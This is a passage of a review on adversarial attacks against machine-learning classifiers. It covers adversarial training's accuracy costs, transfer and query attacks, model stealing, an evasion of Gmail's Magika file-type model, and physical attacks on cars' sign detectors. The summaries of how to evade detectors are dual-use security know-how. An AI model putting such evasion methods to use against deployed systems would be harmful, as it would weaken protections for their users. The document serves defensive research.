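| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The choice of baseline roughly doubles the apparent loss of accuracy. Matching models by year makes almost no difference, because the best ordinary models came out early and no later ones surpassed them. The best ordinary model often has a different design from the robust one, so comparing the two includes accuracy gains unrelated to security. That comparison is useful to a buyer who wants the most accurate product, but the last column is a better guide for a developer deciding whether to use adversarial training on a given network.

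Even the last column is approximate. For CIFAR-100 it rests on 10 of the 38 models. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of training the models himself. For ImageNet he used accuracies from each network's original training recipe, although better recipes now exist, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models used extra training data. Both probably make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

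An ordinary CIFAR-10 model in this comparison typically gets 96% of images right, so a 7.9-point drop means about 12 mistakes per 100 ordinary images instead of 4.

### The best robust models

Averages over a leaderboard include many old models. The most robust model for each dataset and budget does considerably better:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
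|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four come from the same 2024 method, MeanSparse, which adjusts a network after adversarial training. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, so researchers have improved both figures at once, and against a tougher set of attacks. This supports the view that part of the early loss of accuracy came from poor methods. But the newest model on the leaderboard when Bunzel made his comparison was also from 2024, so these figures don't show whether anyone has narrowed the gap since.

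Another 2024 method, MixedNUTS, loses the least clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, scoring 4.3 points below the best ordinary model. It combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. The combination matches the ordinary classifier's accuracy on most clean images, but it also gives attackers an ordinary classifier to exploit.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, go further and say that developers can now make very large models robust without losing clean accuracy. That claim fits only a few models in Bunzel's comparison, which match the clean accuracy of an ordinary model of similar design or, in the best case, exceed it by 0.4 points. The average robust ImageNet model was 8.5 points behind.

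These figures don't apply to language models, whose developers often rely on filters and on training the model to refuse. With these defenses, the system turns away some harmless requests and uses extra computation on every request. A filter that wrongly blocked one harmless request in 200 would count as a loss of half a percentage point in the terms used here, but its owner would have to measure that on real traffic rather than on an image benchmark.

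### Protection against attackers who know less

The ordering property implies that white-box robustness carries over to black-box attackers, but it doesn't show how much better a model does against them. Djilani and colleagues measured this on ImageNet with nine transfer attacks and four query-based attacks, two of which also use surrogates. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's answer, and limited every change to 4/255 per pixel.

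They first compared two copies of the same standard network, ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. All but two of the attacks changed more than 40% of the ordinary network's answers, while none changed more than 17% of the adversarially trained one's. The table shows the three attacks they singled out as the most effective recent ones, along with the results for Swin-L, a much larger model with more advanced adversarial training.

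| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV (transfer) | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA (surrogates and queries) | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES (surrogates and queries) | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

The most successful black-box attack on both robust models was Square, which uses only queries. It changed 16.1% of the smaller model's answers and 8.7% of the larger one's. AutoAttack, which represents a fully informed attacker, changed 43.8% and 26.0%. White-box figures therefore considerably understate how well adversarial training protects against black-box attackers.

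These rates leave out the images that a model gets wrong without any attack. AutoAttack failed to change 56% of the smaller model's answers, but that model's robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 35%, largely because many of the unchanged answers were already wrong. An owner comparing a robust model with an ordinary one has to count those mistakes too.

Protection against black-box attacks also stopped improving before white-box protection did. Within the same family of advanced defences, larger models did slightly better against AutoAttack, but not consistently so against the black-box attacks. A company that expects only black-box attackers may therefore gain little from trying to get the last few points of white-box robustness.

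The weakness of MixedNUTS also showed up in these tests. An ImageNet version of it ranked second on RobustBench, yet against seven of the black-box attacks it did worse than networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues think this is because attackers usually build their attacks on ordinary models, and MixedNUTS contains one. So the model with the best white-box score isn't always the best choice against black-box attackers. This doesn't contradict the ordering property, which compares different attackers facing one model.

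The transfer attacks in these comparisons used only ordinary surrogates, which, as Fenaux and colleagues found, makes a defended target look more robust than it is. When Djilani and colleagues switched to robust surrogates, success against robust targets rose by about 6.4 percentage points on average. BASES, for example, went from changing 1.3% of Swin-L's answers to 12.6%, still less than half of what AutoAttack achieved. The same switch reduced success against an ordinary target by about 35 points, so attackers need some idea of whether the target has a defence.

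The protection also extends beyond the assumed limit on the attacker's changes. When attacks could alter each pixel by up to 16/255, four times that limit, most still changed fewer than 20% of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's answers. The exceptions were TREMBA and the two attacks that relied on queries alone.

### Protection against realistic attacks

Spam and malware must still work after an attacker has altered them, and training against realistic attacks, which meet this condition, is slow. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as unrealistic ones. They tested whether training on the faster, unrealistic attacks also protects against realistic ones.

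They chose three kinds of classifier for which other researchers had already built realistic attacks:

- For text, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, while the unrealistic one introduced misspellings.
- For botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the realistic attack changed records of network traffic but kept them physically possible. The unrealistic one changed the numbers freely.
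- For Windows malware, the realistic attack altered the program file itself and checked that it still worked. The unrealistic ones changed only the list of numbers that the detector computes from the file.

The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack after each kind of training. Within each row, both kinds of training used the same number of attacked examples.

| Task | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
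|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on examples from unrealistic attacks gave complete protection against the botnet attack, some protection for text and almost none for malware. The malware result is for a gradient-based attack, and training on two other unrealistic attacks made the detector slightly worse. Using four times as many unrealistic examples brought no lasting improvement for text or malware, so the problem was the kind of example rather than the number.

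Dyrmishi and colleagues explained the differences by comparing how the two kinds of attack moved each input. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the averages were 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. In the botnet case, both attacks also relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. The realistic malware attack moved its inputs about 2,000 times as far as the gradient attack did. Similar directions don't guarantee protection, since text scored almost as high as botnet traffic but got much less protection. Replacing words with synonyms also produced a wider range of altered sentences than misspelling them did.

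Clean accuracy suffered much less than it does with images. Training on realistic attacks raised the malware detector's clean accuracy from 90.6% to 91.2%, left the news classifier's almost unchanged, and lowered the film-review classifier's from 83.7% to 80.5%. One botnet detector lost more. Its score for telling botnet traffic from normal traffic, on which guessing would earn 50, dropped from 80.0 to 71.9 with realistic training but only to 78.8 with training on attacks that are easier to generate. The large losses measured on photographs are therefore a poor guide to what a company should expect in another field.

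The 95.2% for malware is probably optimistic, because the detector was trained and tested on the same attack. For text, there is some evidence that the protection extends to other attacks, since training on one synonym attack raised accuracy on film reviews under a different one from 12.2% to 27.5%. None of the tests included an attacker who had studied the hardened model and designed a new attack.

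The malware test is also an imperfect test of white-box hardening, because the detector was a random forest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees and has no usable gradient, so the researchers computed the gradient attack on a separate neural network. The failure still fits Gilmer and colleagues' result with handwritten digits, because the realistic malware attack also needed no knowledge of the detector's internals, only changes that the training had left out.

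## Whether keeping a model secret limits its attackers

A company can avoid much of the accuracy loss from adversarial training if its attackers never get close to full knowledge of the model. Whether they do depends on how well they can make up for not having the weights. They might develop the attack on a similar model, learn from the target's answers, use those answers to train a copy, or obtain the weights themselves.

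### Transfer attacks on commercial services

Transfer attacks, which need a surrogate but no queries, work very well against undefended models in the laboratory. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the best attack raised the average error rate of undefended classifiers from 6.0% to 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.2% to 71.1% on ImageNet.

Commercial services have resisted attack much better. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Alibaba (Aliyun) and Baidu. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on the same 200 pictures, which gave 36,000 altered images for each of two tasks. The table shows the average results for object recognition with ResNet surrogates.

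| Service | Missed the correct object | Gave the surrogate's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The last column matters to attackers who need a particular wrong answer. Earlier researchers had concluded that such attacks almost never transfer, but here they sometimes did. A service can return several labels for one picture, so it may give the wrong label and the right one together. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the ten kinds of object tested and on how they matched each service's labels to their own.

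The gap between these rates and the laboratory ones isn't all due to secrecy. Fenaux and colleagues' figures are for the best of nine attacks, while Mao and colleagues averaged over strong and weak attacks, most of them old. Many of Mao and colleagues' surrogates were also trained on only a few thousand pictures. They describe their averages as what an inexperienced attacker could expect from choosing a method at random. Their measure also counts pictures that a service would have got wrong without any attack, which raises their success rates and narrows the gap.

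A low success rate doesn't protect a service that lets people keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 6.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average to succeed.

Secrecy did make it harder for an attacker to choose a surrogate in advance. Laboratory studies had recommended simple surrogates and found that one family of networks, VGG, transferred best, but neither rule held for the commercial services.

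### Guessing the training data and architecture

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) had the same problem when they tried to test large companies' models for *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They needed data to train a surrogate but did not know what data the companies had used. They then set up an experiment in which they could control what the attacker got wrong.

The experiment used three simple tasks: telling cats from dogs, bicycles from motorbikes, and men from women. Each task had one set of pictures collected through Bing and another through Google. Three network architectures were trained on each set, with four different proportions of the two classes. Each model then served as a surrogate for attacking every model trained for the same task. Across 13 kinds of attack, this came to nearly 13,000 tests.

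Architecture made the clearest difference. Attacks did better when surrogate and target shared an architecture, even if their pictures came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, success rates fell sharply, often to almost nothing. Even the strongest attack, which was designed for transfer, did much worse across architectures, though it succeeded nearly every time in half of the scenarios for telling men from women. Attacks transferred best on that task, where the models were least accurate, and worst on bicycles and motorbikes, where the models were almost perfect.

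The balance of the two classes in the target's training data also mattered. When one class was rare, an attacker could easily disguise its members as the common class, but the reverse was very hard. This is a problem for malware and hate-speech detectors, because the inputs attackers want to disguise usually belong to the rarer class.

Attackers with a poor surrogate can also attack without one. Alecci and colleagues tried crude changes such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square. These beat the model-based attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons, depending on the task, and mostly when the surrogate and target had different architectures. But they considered changes of up to 30% of each pixel's range, far above the usual perturbation budgets, so the results apply to attackers who don't need to be subtle.

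Hiding the architecture may help less against newer attacks. Fenaux and colleagues' best attacks worked on dozens of models with many different architectures, and a company can't choose which attack it will face.

### How many queries replace the weights

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to guess which surrogate resembles it, but can still use one. Suya and colleagues call this a hybrid attack. The surrogate provides a good starting point or narrows the search, and the attacker may refine the surrogate using the target's outputs.

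With unlimited queries, the attacker could learn the target's answer to every input and would then know as much about its behaviour as someone with the weights. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries it takes to get halfway there. Let $\mathrm{AR}(f,\epsilon)$ be the highest error rate that a white-box attacker can cause in model $f$ within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and $\mathrm{AR}(f,A)$ the error rate that attacker $A$ causes within the same budget. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries $q$ with which some attacker can achieve

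$$\Pr_{S}\left[\,\mathrm{AR}(f_S, A) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{AR}(f_S,\epsilon)\right] \ge 0.99,$$

where $f_S$ is the model that results from a random training set $S$. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the distribution of the data and the training method. They lack only the training set and any random numbers used in training. This is close to the least knowledge that Carlini and colleagues would assume.

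Głuch and Urbanke proved a minimum for $q$. In their setting each answer is one of two labels, so $q$ queries can produce at most $2^q$ different series of answers. The attacker can therefore end up with at most $2^q$ different plans for altering inputs. Suppose that no single plan works against more than a fraction $p$ of the models that training might have produced. All the plans together then work against at most $2^q p$ of them. For this to reach 99%, the attacker needs

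$$q \;\ge\; \log_2\frac{0.99}{p}.$$

If the best plan works against one possible model in a thousand, the attacker needs at least 10 queries, and if it works against one in a million, at least 20. The true number could be far higher, but even a strict limit on queries would usually allow 20. A good transfer attack is a single plan that works against most models, so $p$ is close to 1 and the formula no longer guarantees that the attacker needs any queries.

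The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the type of model. Głuch and Urbanke considered points on two parallel lines, where each line is a class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. The number of queries needed to attack it grows in proportion to the number of training examples, because the attacker can't infer the rest of the boundary from one stretch of it. If a classifier separates the same points with a straight line, the attacker needs only a few queries, because two points on the boundary determine all of it. The researchers have no general result for neural networks but suspect that these are far less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers.

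They also found a case in which accuracy and robustness go together, unlike in the task by Tsipras and colleagues. If a model's ordinary error rate is $\delta$ and a white-box attacker can raise it to $\eta$, then under certain conditions

$$q \;\ge\; \log_2\frac{\eta}{3C\delta},$$

where $C$ is larger when the errors are more concentrated on particular inputs. More accurate models get a better guarantee, but only slowly. With $C = 1$, a model that gets 1% of ordinary inputs wrong, and that a white-box attacker can always fool, has a guarantee of 6 queries. One of the networks they discuss had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$ and a white-box error rate of one half. Even that would guarantee only 64.

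Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) use another definition in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*. Their perfect attacker finds an adversarial example wherever one exists, and they count the queries it needs for a given number of inputs. They show that where such an attacker can succeed with few queries chosen in advance, a developer can learn a robust model from few examples.

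Developers often have to rely on published experiments, which tend to make attacks look weaker or more resource-intensive than they are. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones designed for attackers who knew less. When they gave one older attack the same surrogate models as the newer one, the newer attack was no longer better. They also criticise comparisons that give every transfer attack the same number of steps, because attackers care about time, and some attacks can run more steps in the same time and succeed more often. A company that sets its query limit just below the number reported in a paper may therefore still allow enough queries for an attack to succeed.

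### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also use queries to build a surrogate. They send the target many inputs, record its answers, and train their own model to reproduce them. They can then run white-box attacks on the surrogate for as long as they like, without the target's owner seeing them, and send the target only the resulting adversarial inputs.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on this method, usually called model stealing, in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. They found 97 papers that introduced ways to copy a model's behaviour, 47 of them for image classifiers. In some, the attacker has data like the target's own, while in others the attacker uses unrelated pictures or artificial inputs. The largest query budgets exceed a million. At least a dozen of the 47 needed only the target's labels, not its scores.

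Researchers judge a copy of a model by its accuracy (how often it gives the correct label), its fidelity (how often it agrees with the target model), and its transferability (how often adversarial examples built on it also fool the target). An attacker who wants adversarial examples needs only transferability, so a copy too inaccurate to resell may still be good enough. A company therefore can't conclude that its model is safe from these attacks just because nobody could build a competing product from the model's answers.

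It is hard to say how well copying works in general, because Oliynyk and colleagues found that few of the papers clearly stated what the attacker knew, and only a small fraction could be compared with each other. The earlier example of gradient-based explanations shows that how much an interface reveals can matter as much as how often an attacker may use it.

### The published model in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and eight colleagues at Google, covers several levels of secrecy in one working system, Gmail's malware scanner. It examines a model called Magika, which Gmail uses after checking attachments for known malware. Magika and some simpler tools identify each file's type so that Gmail can send it to a specialised scanner. If Magika mistakes the type, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise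 the threat.

Google had published Magika, and the team found that Gmail was using the same weights. Anyone could therefore have carried out a white-box attack on this part of an otherwise secret system. In seven common file formats, the team made Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing at most 13 bytes in each, and the files still worked. With more changes, they succeeded every time.

These rates are for Magika alone. To test the whole scanner, the team sent one altered malicious PDF to their own Gmail account, and Gmail delivered it. This shows that an attack was possible under the conditions they chose, but not how often it would work. Gmail's other checks would have stopped some versions of the attack.

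The team then looked for a defence that would let Google keep the public version and use a different, private one in Gmail. They assumed that attackers would know the method but not the private weights. The simplest option was to retrain the same design from a different random start. An attack built on one such model and allowed to change 10 bytes worked 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the weights. But when the attacker trained more models and built the attack on all of them together, the success rate rose close to that of an attacker with the weights.

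Other secrets failed in much the same way. Using a different architecture helped until the attacker trained surrogates with a variety of architectures. Secretly changing which parts of a file the model reads also helped, but an attacker with thousands of surrogates could still get above 90%. An attacker who could also send test files to the live system could narrow down the secret settings and needed less computing power. Training the public model to have different gradients from the private one slowed the attacker down but didn't stop them.

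Adversarial training reduced accuracy too much. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered the share of ordinary files identified correctly from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles each file with a secret key before the model reads it. The team used a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has at least ten. One round had little effect on accuracy, while more rounds would have hidden more but destroyed the patterns that the model needs. An attacker with 512 surrogate models, each trained with a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time, even when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

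Comparing the keyed model with the other private models is a fairer way to measure the key's effect. Large numbers of surrogates largely restored the attack against those models but not against the keyed one. Comparing results before and after the key was added doesn't isolate its effect, because the first attacker had the production weights and the second didn't.

Of the defences discussed so far, this one's key is also the closest to a cryptographic key, because it is small and attackers may know everything else about the method. But the model has to learn from files scrambled with its key, so changing the key means retraining the model, whereas replacing an encryption key takes moments. The team doesn't claim that the defence works against someone who obtains the weights and key, or who can make a very large number of queries. Changing many bytes at random can still confuse the model.

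### What a defender gains by moving in secret

Many of these results depend on whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. In white-box and query attacks, the attacker can study the target before settling on the final input, so they move second. In Fenaux and colleagues' treatment of transfer attacks, both sides in effect move at once if the attacker knows nothing about the target.

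In this game, the defender uses either an ordinary model or a defended one, and the attacker picks a surrogate of either kind. The table shows the share of ImageNet images that the defender's model misclassified under one of the stronger attacks, averaged over many models.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

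If the attacker can see which model the defender chose, the defender does best with a defended model. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.4%. If the attacker can't see the choice, the defender can do slightly better by using an undefended model 21.5% of the time. The error rate is then 36.1% whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so concealment reduces it by about 0.3 points.

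On CIFAR-10, hiding whether the model had a defence did not help against the same attack. A defended model did better whichever surrogate the attacker used, so a sensible attacker would assume the target was defended.

The defender gains because the attacker can't tell which model will handle a particular picture, so this result isn't a general case against openness. Knowing the odds wouldn't help the attacker, because at 21.5% both surrogates do equally well. The defender could publish its whole strategy and keep only the individual draws secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. The game's transparent version doesn't allow this, because the defender has to commit to one kind of model.

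The game leaves out some things a real attacker could learn. A company that chose one model at random and kept it would lose the advantage once an attacker worked out which model it was, perhaps by trying one picture made with each kind of surrogate. Choosing a model at random for each picture avoids this, but then an attacker can submit the same picture until the weaker model receives it.

### Controls on what attackers can learn

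Instead of hiding the model's design, a company can limit what people learn by using it.

**Returning only labels** reduces the information in each answer. In Głuch and Urbanke's argument, an answer with 1,000 distinguishable values would cut the minimum number of queries from 20 to 2. But removing the scores doesn't stop attacks. Brendel and colleagues showed that an attack can work with only labels, and attackers can also copy a model from labels alone. Removing the scores also takes away information that ordinary customers presumably find useful, since the commercial services that Mao and colleagues tested returned several labels with a confidence score for each.

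Fenaux and colleagues write that proper limits on the number of queries can counter most query attacks, though they didn't test this. Limits should work well against an attacker who needs thousands of answers and has one account. They do less against a hybrid attack, which may need few queries, and nothing against a transfer attack. Copying the model takes many queries, but a patient attacker can spread them over time or many accounts, which is easier with a network of infected computers like those Facebook's spammers controlled.

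Query attacks often submit long series of nearly identical inputs, so a service can store recent inputs and look for close matches. This could catch an attack well before it reached a fixed query limit, and ordinary customers would rarely notice. But it wouldn't catch a transfer attack that sends a single input, or someone copying the model with a varied set of ordinary pictures. Attackers who know about the detector can also make their queries less alike, though this would probably slow their search.

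A query detector is a defence too, so its designers need to test it against adaptive attacks. Tests with standard query attacks aren't enough, because those attacks aren't designed to avoid detection. The noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had also seemed to work until attackers took it into account.

### When secrecy lasts and when it runs out

Secrecy gives the most protection when the attacker has no good surrogate and gets few attempts with little feedback. A company that trains an unusual model on private records and checks each failure by hand may meet these conditions. Even then, the secret must be something an attacker can't reproduce using public methods. The Gmail team's private weights didn't meet this requirement, since anyone could train similar models. The key did much better because models trained with other keys were poor surrogates.

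In most other cases secrecy delays attackers, who need more computing power, queries or failed attempts to succeed. This delay can still be useful. If a company retrains its model or changes its key every month, and an attacker needs two months to catch up, the attacker may never get a reliable method. But retraining by the same method helps less than it appears to, because attacks built on several old versions may work on the new one. The delay also shrinks as computing gets cheaper and attack methods improve, even if the model stays the same.

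An attacker may also get the weights directly. An insider can copy them, and Oliynyk and colleagues mention attacks that recover a model's architecture or weights from a device's power use, electromagnetic signals or timing. They also note that the law protects models as trade secrets, so an owner whose model leaks may have no legal protection left. A single leak would let attackers defeat a defence like PubDef, which has no white-box robustness.

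Open-weight models are the extreme case, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An attacker can compute gradients and make unlimited queries on their own computer, where the developer can't count the queries or look for suspicious patterns. The developer can release a better version but can't recall the old one. The white-box assumption is therefore accurate for these models, and a defence that depends on limiting access doesn't protect published copies.

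A company that builds its service on an open-weight model can keep only part of its system secret. It can fine-tune the model, put a private filter in front of it and limit queries, but its attackers still start with a surrogate closely related to the target. The Gmail results suggest that private retraining alone won't stop them for long. If the public model is one part of a larger system, the company should test that part against a white-box attacker even if everything else is secret.

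## What attackers know and do in practice

Experiments show what an attacker can do with a model's weights, a surrogate or a thousand queries, but not how many companies let outsiders have any of these. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work on AI systems in industry about this, and compared their answers with the access that researchers assume when they design attacks.

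### The access that companies give outsiders

For a survey published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Grosse and colleagues recruited participants from 21 April to 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and machine learning Slack groups. They accepted anyone currently working with AI, except people who said they used only products such as ChatGPT. Participants were anonymous and unpaid.

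Four of the 43 questions were about who could access a system's training data, inputs, weights and outputs. Participants distinguished access by employees and clients from access by third parties, meaning anyone at all. Those with several projects answered for one.

| What third parties could do | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see the outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Submit inputs without seeing the outputs | 7.4% |
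| Submit inputs, see the outputs and get the training data | 2.6% |
| Submit inputs, see the outputs and get the weights | 1.8% |
| All of these | 1.8% |
| Unknown (participant skipped at least one question) | 25.1% |

For white-box evasion, an attacker needs the model's weights and a way to submit an altered input. Grosse and colleagues found that third parties had both in 4.1% of cases, or about 11 of the 271 participants. The share rose to 34.6%, about 94 participants, for black-box evasion, which doesn't require the weights.

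These percentages include the people who skipped questions, so they are probably a little low. Excluding the 68 people with incomplete answers could raise the black-box share to as much as 46%.

The survey also covered how many queries a third party could make. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the smallest number of queries that the attack needed in each of 11 papers on black-box evasion.

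| Queries | Participants who allowed this many | Papers whose attack needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most papers assumed a number of queries that almost no company had set as its limit. Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favor.

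The mismatch matters less than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against any company that allows more, as about 24% of participants did. An attack that needed only a handful of queries would work against at most another 20%. A low limit also doesn't stop every attacker, since the winners of the 2021 phishing contest averaged fewer than five queries per success.

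### What the survey can't show

The 4.1% figure covers only systems whose weights outsiders can get, so it leaves out those whose weights they can only approximate. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model on their own data. An attacker who can get the same original model starts with a closely related surrogate. A company may even deploy public weights unchanged, as Google did with a published model in Gmail. Grosse and colleagues asked about fine-tuning because of the risk of hidden backdoors, so they didn't work out how many of the original models were public.

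Attackers can't use query attacks on the 7.4% of systems that accept inputs but return nothing, but they can still try transfer attacks. PubDef's designers had this situation in mind. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer attacks when the attacker knows neither the model nor its data.

All these figures measure access, not attacks. A company may let anyone query a model that nobody has a reason to fool, and attackers may try every day to evade a detector they can't query. The participants also described only the routes of access they knew about, which would leave out a thief or a dishonest employee. Grosse and colleagues say the real threat may be higher for this reason.

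They found no statistically significant link between participants' knowledge of AI security and the access they reported. They suggest that the business model, application or industry may explain the access better. If so, a company's security staff may have to take outside access as given and choose a threat model to fit it.

The sample has limits too. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, but that calculation applies only to a random sample, and they recruited participants through social media and personal networks. About three quarters of the participants' companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America.

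The survey answers are also more than three years old. They leave out companies that only used a chatbot in 2023, and many companies have since built products on language models. A public chatbot has to accept queries and return answers, so the share of systems open to black-box attacks may well have grown, but the survey can't show by how much.

Two newer surveys don't fill the gap, because neither measured what outsiders can access. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. It found that people with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no detectable difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about a range of AI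 risks, including attacks on AI systems.

### Attacks on commercial cars

Field tests give more direct evidence for a few products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-detector attacks on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The attacks aimed to make the cars miss a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The researchers had no access to the models running in the cars and built every attack on public ones. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind, but tests before the 2024 study had each covered only one car model.

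Wang and colleagues chose the three attacks that had transferred between models in earlier physical tests. They built each attack on two surrogate models and tried it on every sign that each car could recognise, which made 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives. Only two combinations ever worked, an overall success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

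Those two worked all three times. Both were against the stop-sign detector of the same car, and neither affected that car's speed-limit detector. The original papers were a poor guide to which attacks would succeed:

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

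Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to how the cars use their detectors. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for as little as one second, and kept it there until they had driven past. An attacker hiding a sign from such a car must fool the detector at every moment when it might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments, and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of drives. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access.

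Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't real, because a single success is enough. If the attacker has ten chances during a drive and each has a 10% probability of success, the attack works on 65% of drives. Memory can therefore make one attack much harder and another much easier, even when the attackers' knowledge stays the same.

Memory doesn't explain the pattern across the four cars. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the car that two of the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors must also matter, and the attacker couldn't learn about these in advance because the detectors were secret.

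A determined attacker could also borrow or rent a car, as Wang and colleagues did, try many attacks in private and use only the one that works. For that attacker, the two combinations that never failed matter more than the 6.7% success rate across all combinations. Private testing is harder with a system that runs only on a company's servers, where each failed attempt may leave a trace.

The tests were small, so some attacks that appeared to fail completely may sometimes work. An attack with a 40% success rate has about a one-in-five chance of failing three times in a row. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on a car-park roof in sunny weather, and they rebuilt all three attacks themselves because none of the original teams had released its code. They estimate that the brands they tested account for at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023, but other models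 from those brands may behave differently.

The results show that an attacker with no inside knowledge can sometimes succeed against a real product by altering its input. They don't answer the objection by Gilmer and colleagues that knocking a stop sign over is easier than altering it.

### The dispute over intrusion detectors

Network intrusion detectors are harder to test from outside than cars. Researchers have published many attacks on them, but Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy, of Carleton University in Canada, have argued since 2023 that most would fail in practice. The March 2026 revision of their paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, gives three main reasons:

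- An outsider can't see the detector's scores or even its verdicts, so there is nothing to learn from queries.
- Many published attacks change the list of numbers that the model reads. A real attacker can change only the traffic itself, and the change has to survive the conversion into those numbers without making the intrusion useless.
- Owners retrain their detectors on recent traffic. In the paper's experiments, this weakened gradient attacks even when the new training data included no attacked examples.

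According to the paper, attacks without queries are the most practical. The attacker can change traffic at random, which gives inconsistent results, or train a surrogate on similar data and hope that the attack transfers to the target. The second option makes the paper's case against evasion weaker than its title suggests, especially since the attacker can retrain the surrogate on recent traffic too.

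Other research answers only some of these objections. In the botnet experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, an attack that produced only physically possible traffic records reduced an undefended detector's accuracy to 0%, so the need for realistic traffic is not always much of an obstacle. But that was a laboratory detector, so the experiment can't show that an outsider could do the same to a company's live system. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, an earlier survey by Martins and colleagues found that many attacks could be effective but that researchers had not tested their practicality enough.

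In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy published a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*. After testing about 2,200 configurations, they recommended small networks with few input features and no special defence. With a large perturbation budget, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against their preferred network, and more than half the time against deeper networks with adversarial training.

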